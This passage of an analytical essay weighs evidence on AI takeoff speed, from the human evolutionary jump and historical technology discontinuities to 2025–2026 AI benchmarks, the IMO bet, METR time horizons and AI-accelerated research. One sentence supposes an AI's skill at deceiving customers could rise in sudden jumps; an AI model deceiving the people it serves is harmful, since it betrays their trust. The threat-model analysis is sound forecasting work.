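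| 70% | 1.4 | 14% | 59% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 27% | 77% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% | 91% |
| 3% | 33 | 79% | 97% |

Two people could agree about every fossil and start at the same 10 percent, yet one could end at 14 percent and the other at 79, mostly because they disagree about the number in the first column.

That number should cover every way humans could have jumped without intelligence being jumpy, not just Christiano's explanation. Adding two other explanations, each with an independent 20 percent chance of producing a jump, would bring the total to 55 percent, and the belief would rise only from 10 to 17 percent. Pope, who thinks the backlog of lost learning made a jump nearly certain, is in effect using the top row of the table.

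But Christiano overstates his case in one place. Taking the arguments for a fast takeoff together, he concludes that none of them undermines gradual progress at all, because each is consistent with it. An observation can be consistent with a hypothesis and still count against it. By the calculation above, the human jump should lower a 90 percent belief in gradual progress to 73 percent. Weak arguments also add up if they are independent. Four with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5, enough to raise a 10 percent belief to 36 percent. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* concludes more carefully that evolution doesn't reveal much about AI but is still weak evidence for a jump.

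### Whether the rival explanation is an excuse

Yudkowsky thinks the number in the first column should be low. He complains that theories which "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often aren't very probable to begin with. Someone who has already seen the human jump can always think of a special reason for it.

It is fairer to estimate the number by imagining an observer who understood natural selection and studied apes seven million years ago. To predict the jump as Christiano explains it, the observer would have had to expect three things: that selection had so far neglected skills such as invention and teaching, that it would begin to favour them in some species, and that large improvements would then be easy to make. If each had a two in three chance, given the ones before it, the explanation had about a 30 percent chance. If each had a one in three chance, the explanation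 had about a 4 percent chance, and someone who gave jumpy intelligence a 10 percent chance should raise that to 75 percent. So people who differ moderately about each part can disagree greatly about what the human case implies.

It is equally suspect to assume that if power rises abruptly with intelligence, the jump was certain to come with humans. Anyone who held that view might have expected the first mice or monkeys to take over the world. It is also easier to place the jump between apes and humans after the fact.

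### Chimpanzees and leopards

We can test the idea on more than one case by looking at other animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short online essay, points out that chimpanzees don't dominate lions and leopards as humans dominate chimpanzees. Chimpanzees hardly reshape their surroundings, and lions and leopards quite often kill them. The essay finds no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it or is safe from the others. It concludes that some qualitative difference separates humans from all other animals, and that nobody has shown whether a similar difference would separate us from future AI.

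These comparisons count against the simple rule that a cleverer species wins. They count less against a threshold, since chimpanzees and leopards could both be below it. One reader of the essay objected that we still have only one example of a species above the threshold. Comparing humans with more animals doesn't add independent cases, because humans dominate chimpanzees, lions and crows as a result of the same change in the human line.

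Most increases in animal intelligence didn't bring a jump in power, since we see no jumps other than the human one. But a developer who builds ever more capable systems may pass through many such increases, and only one of them has to bring a jump. To estimate how likely that is, we need to know how often the whole progression from a simple mind to a human one includes a jump, and we have seen only one such progression completed.

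### One dominant species

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky takes humans' lack of rivals as a further clue. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it increased, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up. For example, full grammar should have been far harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, so chimpanzees should have had time to acquire a protolanguage while our ancestors were developing full grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have, though none has taken over the "poison niche" by having far better poison than the next.

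Diminishing returns do keep followers close, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two species are under the same steady selection for intelligence, but one began a million years before the other. Six million years after the first began, the second will have 91 percent of the leader's intelligence if intelligence grows with the square root of total selection so far, 83 percent if returns are constant, and 69 percent if intelligence grows with the square of total selection.

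But this argument works only if selection was also favouring intelligence in chimpanzees. If it never favoured intelligence much in them, they would have stayed at the same level and the gap would have widened whatever the returns. Christiano believes this is what happened, so the argument can't be used against him without first showing that he is wrong about selection.

The comparison with poison also leaves out competition. A poisonous frog doesn't stop a snake from evolving venom, but people can take the habitat and food that a second intelligent species would need. Suppose that a species crosses the threshold to human-like intelligence once every ten million years on average, and that the first to do so needs 500,000 years to spread and shut out any others. The chance that a second crosses in that time is about 5 percent, so we would expect to find one dominant species even if returns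 fell steeply above the threshold.

For most of the past two million years, hominins had near-equals. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, lived until about 40,000 years ago. They inherited much of their intelligence from the ancestor they shared with us, so they don't count as a separate success. Still, 100,000 years ago there were several similar species at the top, much as Yudkowsky would expect if returns were diminishing. Our present isolation seems to be weak evidence either way. It also isn't an independent second case, because it comes from the same species as the gap with chimpanzees.

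### Complex cells and animal bodies

Natural selection has also produced complex cells and, later, bodies with many cells. These transitions resemble the human one because they came from the same undirected process and opened up possibilities that no earlier organism had. But the cases aren't independent. Animals could not have evolved without complex cells, and humans could not have evolved without both complex cells and many-celled bodies, so we were bound to find both in our past.

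Biologists also remember these changes because they had great consequences. A list of major transitions leaves out the new designs that had little effect, so it can't show how often a new design matters.

Evolutionary history also seems to be a weak guide to engineering. Yudkowsky notes that complex cells and multicellular life may each have taken about a billion years to evolve, yet engineers have had far less trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Life has copied itself from the start, but when he wrote in 2013, engineers hadn't built a machine that could fully copy itself. If difficulty carries over so poorly from evolution to engineering, suddenness may carry over poorly too.

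### How often technologies jump

Technologies are a better source of cases because there are many of them and people made them on purpose. The largest collection is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 measures of progress, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. A discontinuity is "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if the old trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

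Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had one about every thousand years. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats them as a loose upper bound.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history. Its author judges that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of roughly 10 percent. An AI Impacts investigator checked this against the technologies that both projects had examined. AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven that the author had rated as big jumps, which would also suggest about 10 percent. The author then raises the figure to 30 percent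 for AI, but admits there is no principled reason for that number.

So 10 percent is a reasonable starting point for the calculation about jumpy intelligence, though whether a technology will ever jump is a slightly different question. Some of the cases behind that figure are also not independent. Ten events caused all 14 of AI Impacts' large, robust discontinuities. The first non-stop transatlantic flight counts twice, once for passengers and once for military loads, and the *Great Eastern*, a ship that broke the trend in size, later laid the telegraph cable that broke the trend in message speed.

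Measuring jumps in years also makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields. A sudden tenfold increase equals 166 years of progress in a quantity that doubles every 50 years, which counts as large, but only a little over three years in one that doubles every year, which doesn't count. A reader of the second analysis calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar AI project, completed when the biggest known projects cost about $100 million, would have put AI less than four years ahead of its trend. An advance in AI could therefore surprise everyone and still not qualify for AI Impacts' list.

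### What the technological jumps have in common

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes the ten events and what may have caused them. Some jumps reflect what people happened to want. Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 times higher than the previous record, mainly to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons depended on new physics, a critical mass and a sudden, vast investment. Weight for weight, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

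The transatlantic flight of 1919 looks most like the human case. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Planes' speed and range both grew gradually, but the Atlantic record didn't change until a plane could fly the whole distance. That plane crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, intelligence may have grown for a long time before some other ability, such as copying others reliably, allowed it to have much effect.

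Grace also thinks people could have predicted one of the jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who followed the trends in rockets and planes could have seen that the first missile with enough range would far exceed the speed record. A jump in intelligence is harder to predict because nobody knows which threshold to watch.

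Christiano says that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying to improve and can be sudden in anything else. Yudkowsky complains that this explanation is an excuse. AI Impacts' data also help assess that complaint, because AI Impacts separates measures of how well a product does its job from measures of features that are merely good to have.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity of 10 years or more | Trends with one of 100 years or more |
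|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Physical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Christiano's explanation predicts this pattern, and here it appears in cases unrelated to apes. The support is modest, because there are only six performance trends and several of the feature trends overlap. But it is a reason to put the chance of his explanation above the few percent at the bottom of the first table.

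The same pattern is a reason to worry about abilities that developers aren't trying to improve. For example, an AI's usefulness to customers might rise smoothly while its skill at deceiving them rises in jumps.

### Which cases belong together

Yudkowsky lists sudden advances of his own, including nuclear fission, the Wright brothers' airplane and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He accuses Christiano of rejecting all such comparisons while assuming, without saying so, that competitive manufacturing is a suitable one. The accusation is partly fair, since Christiano doesn't defend that choice in detail in his essay. But Yudkowsky picked his examples because they were sudden, so they again show that jumps happen, not how common they are.

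A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to predict a new one. Predicting this way usually works well for familiar tasks. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by asking when they finished last year than by imagining each errand. For advanced AI, though, everyone seems to choose a different class. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and Hanson chose the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Someone online chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far.

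Yudkowsky argues that the method fails when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. He prefers to look for the causes behind a trend, citing an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Unemployment had tended to fall when inflation rose, but the relationship changed once the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers came to expect the inflation. Similarly, invention might not continue at its past pace once the inventors themselves become faster. Yudkowsky concedes that models of hidden causes are hard to fit to so little data and leave much room for error.

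People can, however, combine the two kinds of evidence by taking a starting probability from technologies and then adjusting it for the human case, as in the calculation that went from 10 to 27 percent. Starting at 5 percent would give 15 percent, and starting at 20 would give 45. The result still depends on how likely humans were to jump if intelligence isn't jumpy, which can't be estimated from a collection of inventions.

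## Whether AI's own development has resembled the human case

The AI of the past few years is closer to future AI than any invention on AI Impacts' list. Its development is a useful second case, though unfinished, and both sides made predictions about it in advance. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021, the best-known language model was GPT-3. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and AI systems had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

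### What each side expected

Christiano expected AI to be useful and widely used well before it was powerful enough to transform the world. Likewise, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky forecast that the economy would grow by about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought a company might make money from a weaker system before then, such as a superhuman translator, without world output doubling. He expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, much more advanced than anything on sale. He granted that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but perhaps only by a month or an hour.

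These forecasts are hard to test because steady growth that will continue looks the same as steady growth that is about to end in disaster. But Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the intermediate stages would last and how much AI could do during them, and they found one question about the near future that they could bet on.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the students. Christiano gave this less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve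 the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks the sixth.

The wording was open to some dispute. Yudkowsky had originally talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but in a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano preferred the stricter condition that the AI exist before the contest.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had each solved the same five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. The prediction market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a reader of Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Both models failed on the sixth problem, so Christiano's 4 percent forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem did better than his 8 percent forecast that one would win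 gold.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, since it would suggest that a burst of engineering can matter more than the slow growth of computing power. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

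Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was even less informative. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Epoch AI had also pointed out before the contest that Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 contest. The bet therefore mostly tested how fast AI would get better at mathematics. Christiano underestimated that speed, but a weaker system did come a year before the gold medals, as his general view implies.

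### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The argument about whether AI's abilities arrive suddenly began with GPT-3. In an exchange described by Astral Codex Ten, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the curve at which score a model would become useful. A model that scored 0.95 on one version of the measure was a toy, while one that scored 0.80 was something people wanted to use.

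Yudkowsky called the appeal to such curves a shell game, in which people see abilities jump and are then told that some other quantity rose smoothly. Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in benchmark scores, in the jobs AI does and in what people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic with several digits was one example. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When sums with one wrong digit received partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.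 Both papers can be right, because an ability that developers could have predicted can still appear suddenly to someone who needs every digit to be correct.

ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles, raises the same problem. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The rise was very fast, but it can't show a break from trend. The test's designers wanted puzzles that AI could not yet do, so scores started near zero and there was no earlier trend. The score also depends on the software around the model, since the same model reached 100 percent with a setup adapted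 to OpenAI's systems.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to explain as an effect of scoring. In October, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Many other results had relied on it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open far longer, was also proved with AI's help that month. Sixteen months earlier, the best models had failed to solve the hardest problem in a contest for teenagers.

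A proof either works or doesn't, so gradual gains in reliability could produce a run like this, as in the earlier example of the 18-step tool. But mathematicians care about finished proofs, and those came in quick succession. Of all the records of AI progress, this one looks most like the human case, because long preparation led to a rapid series of achievements that no earlier system had come near. Unlike the human case, it has so far been confined mainly to work that people or computers can check.

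### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

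This is a faster trend, not a jump. According to METR (2026), horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth also sped up before 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on scored tasks). A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

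How dramatic this looks depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. With a one-hour horizon, it gets through an hour without a fatal mistake 50 percent of the time. With a 27-hour horizon, it does so 97.5 percent of the time. Doubling the horizon to 54 hours would require only 98.7 percent. Horizons can therefore grow explosively while hourly reliability rises slowly towards 100 percent. Both measures are accurate, but people who want to hand over a week's work will care more about the horizon.

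The pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. As of early 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) also reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data assuming more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

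Progress has also been uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. If models had recently acquired a general core of the kind Yudkowsky describes, we might expect their judgement to have improved along with their mathematics.

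### The sharp fall in pretraining loss

The clearest break in any AI record so far is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further for particular uses. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

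Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the acceleration is probably real but reports several doubts about it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

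Even a real acceleration could have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the gains were delayed, the flat part of the curve is as unusual as the steep part, and an average over the whole period is fairer. The two lines imply a total fall of about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, or 0.047 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

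This explanation has the same form as Christiano's explanation of the human jump. Pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved for years while other kinds of training did, and easy improvements piled up until the company could use them. If gw is right, the field sometimes lets a valuable ability fall behind the others, contrary to what Christiano expects. But the delay lasted only two years and affected only one company.

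Loss is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a broad index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more useful.

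The opposite happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but broad capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that gains a lot from writing out longer reasoning can score well despite a mediocre loss.

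The development of OpenAI's models closely parallels that of the hominin brain. The models became much more useful while their loss was nearly flat, just as human power over the world grew most after the brain had stopped growing. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same complaint in the argument about GPT-3, and four more years of data have supported it.

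### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to eventually accelerate its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had begun. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found informative.

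*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI was not yet good enough at programming to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. If AI were accelerating its own development, the leading company should have sped up again, but each company sped up only once.

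Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is still uncertain, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power refutes only the strictest views about bottlenecks. He argues that readers who doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up should become more confident in the third stage, because something must have made research more productive. He expects fully automated AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

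Yudkowsky forecast that AI would be mediocre at improving itself for only a month or an hour, which already looks too short. Programmers were using AI to write code in 2021, and by October 2026 AI may have been doubling the pace at a leading company for a year. He could answer that the relevant period hasn't begun, because none of these systems improves itself without people. But that answer would make his forecast harder to test, and people are already getting the kind of warning that Christiano said they would.

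### The test of world output

Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it ever doubles in one. That four-year doubling can't have begun yet, since output is still growing by roughly 3 percent a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave his prediction a 69 percent chance in 2022, slightly less than before his debate with Yudkowsky.

Time may now be short for a slow takeoff in this sense. If annual growth rose to 19 percent at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the first four-year doubling of output would end in late 2030. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and output to explode within the next year or two is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

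The revenue of AI companies leads to a similar conclusion. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. We can put these rates into the earlier model, in which AI output adds to human output and human output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | World growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Christiano's test |
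|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 102% | Slow, just barely |
| 4.7-fold | 53% | Fast |
| Eightfold | 31% | Fast |

In this model, steady growth at the 2025 rate would produce a fast takeoff without any jump in AI output. But revenue is a rough measure of output, and such growth usually slows long before an industry rivals the rest of the economy. Todd also points out that the acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so their combined revenue would grow faster each year even if neither company sped up.

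### How the forecasts compare

The measurements with a clear earlier pace all show acceleration, but by very different amounts.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Earlier progress equal to one recent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 1.9 years |
| Anthropic's capability score | Rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice that rate | About 2 years |
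| Revenue of leading companies | 3.2-fold a year | Eightfold a year | 1.8 years |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fall of 0.022 a year | Fall of 0.156 a year | 7.1 years |

Three of the four accelerations in AI were close to a doubling of speed. Hominin brains and stone tools each sped up about threefold at their fastest, and population growth sped up about 140 times with farming. So AI's development has not yet included an acceleration close to the largest in the human record, though that one came very late.

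Christiano's predictions about the order of events have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Hundreds of millions of people used AI before it could do original mathematics, and it could do original mathematics before it could run a research laboratory by itself. Chimpanzees had no comparable period of usefulness. Companies do have unreleased models that are better than their products, as Yudkowsky expected, but judging by OpenAI's loss figures, its internal model is only one step further along the curve.

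Yudkowsky's views have held up better on speed, at least in mathematics, and on how little one can infer about particular abilities from smooth curves. He was also right that AI could become impressive without visibly changing world growth. His distinction between shallow and deep generality has held up less well. Either the systems that solved the problems of 2026 are still shallow, and shallow systems can do far more than his comparison with chimpanzees suggested, or they are deep, and depth arrived through a series of products that people were already using.

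The recent acceleration doesn't clearly favour either view. A threshold could produce it, but Christiano also expected growth to speed up as AI contributed more to research. The two views differ about how large the gap between one system and the next will be, and so far every leading system has had close competitors.

Those competitors also support Hanson's view that discoveries leak. OpenAI moved ahead with reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic caught up. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives Hanson some further support. Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. That resembles the cultural account of human success, in which what people could learn mattered more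 than changes to the brain. But Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI had turned out even less like Hanson's picture than he had expected, because simple, general methods worked so well. Patel and Han's models all learned by one such method, so although their result supports Hanson's view that content is important, it also supports Yudkowsky's view that absorbing it takes little machinery.
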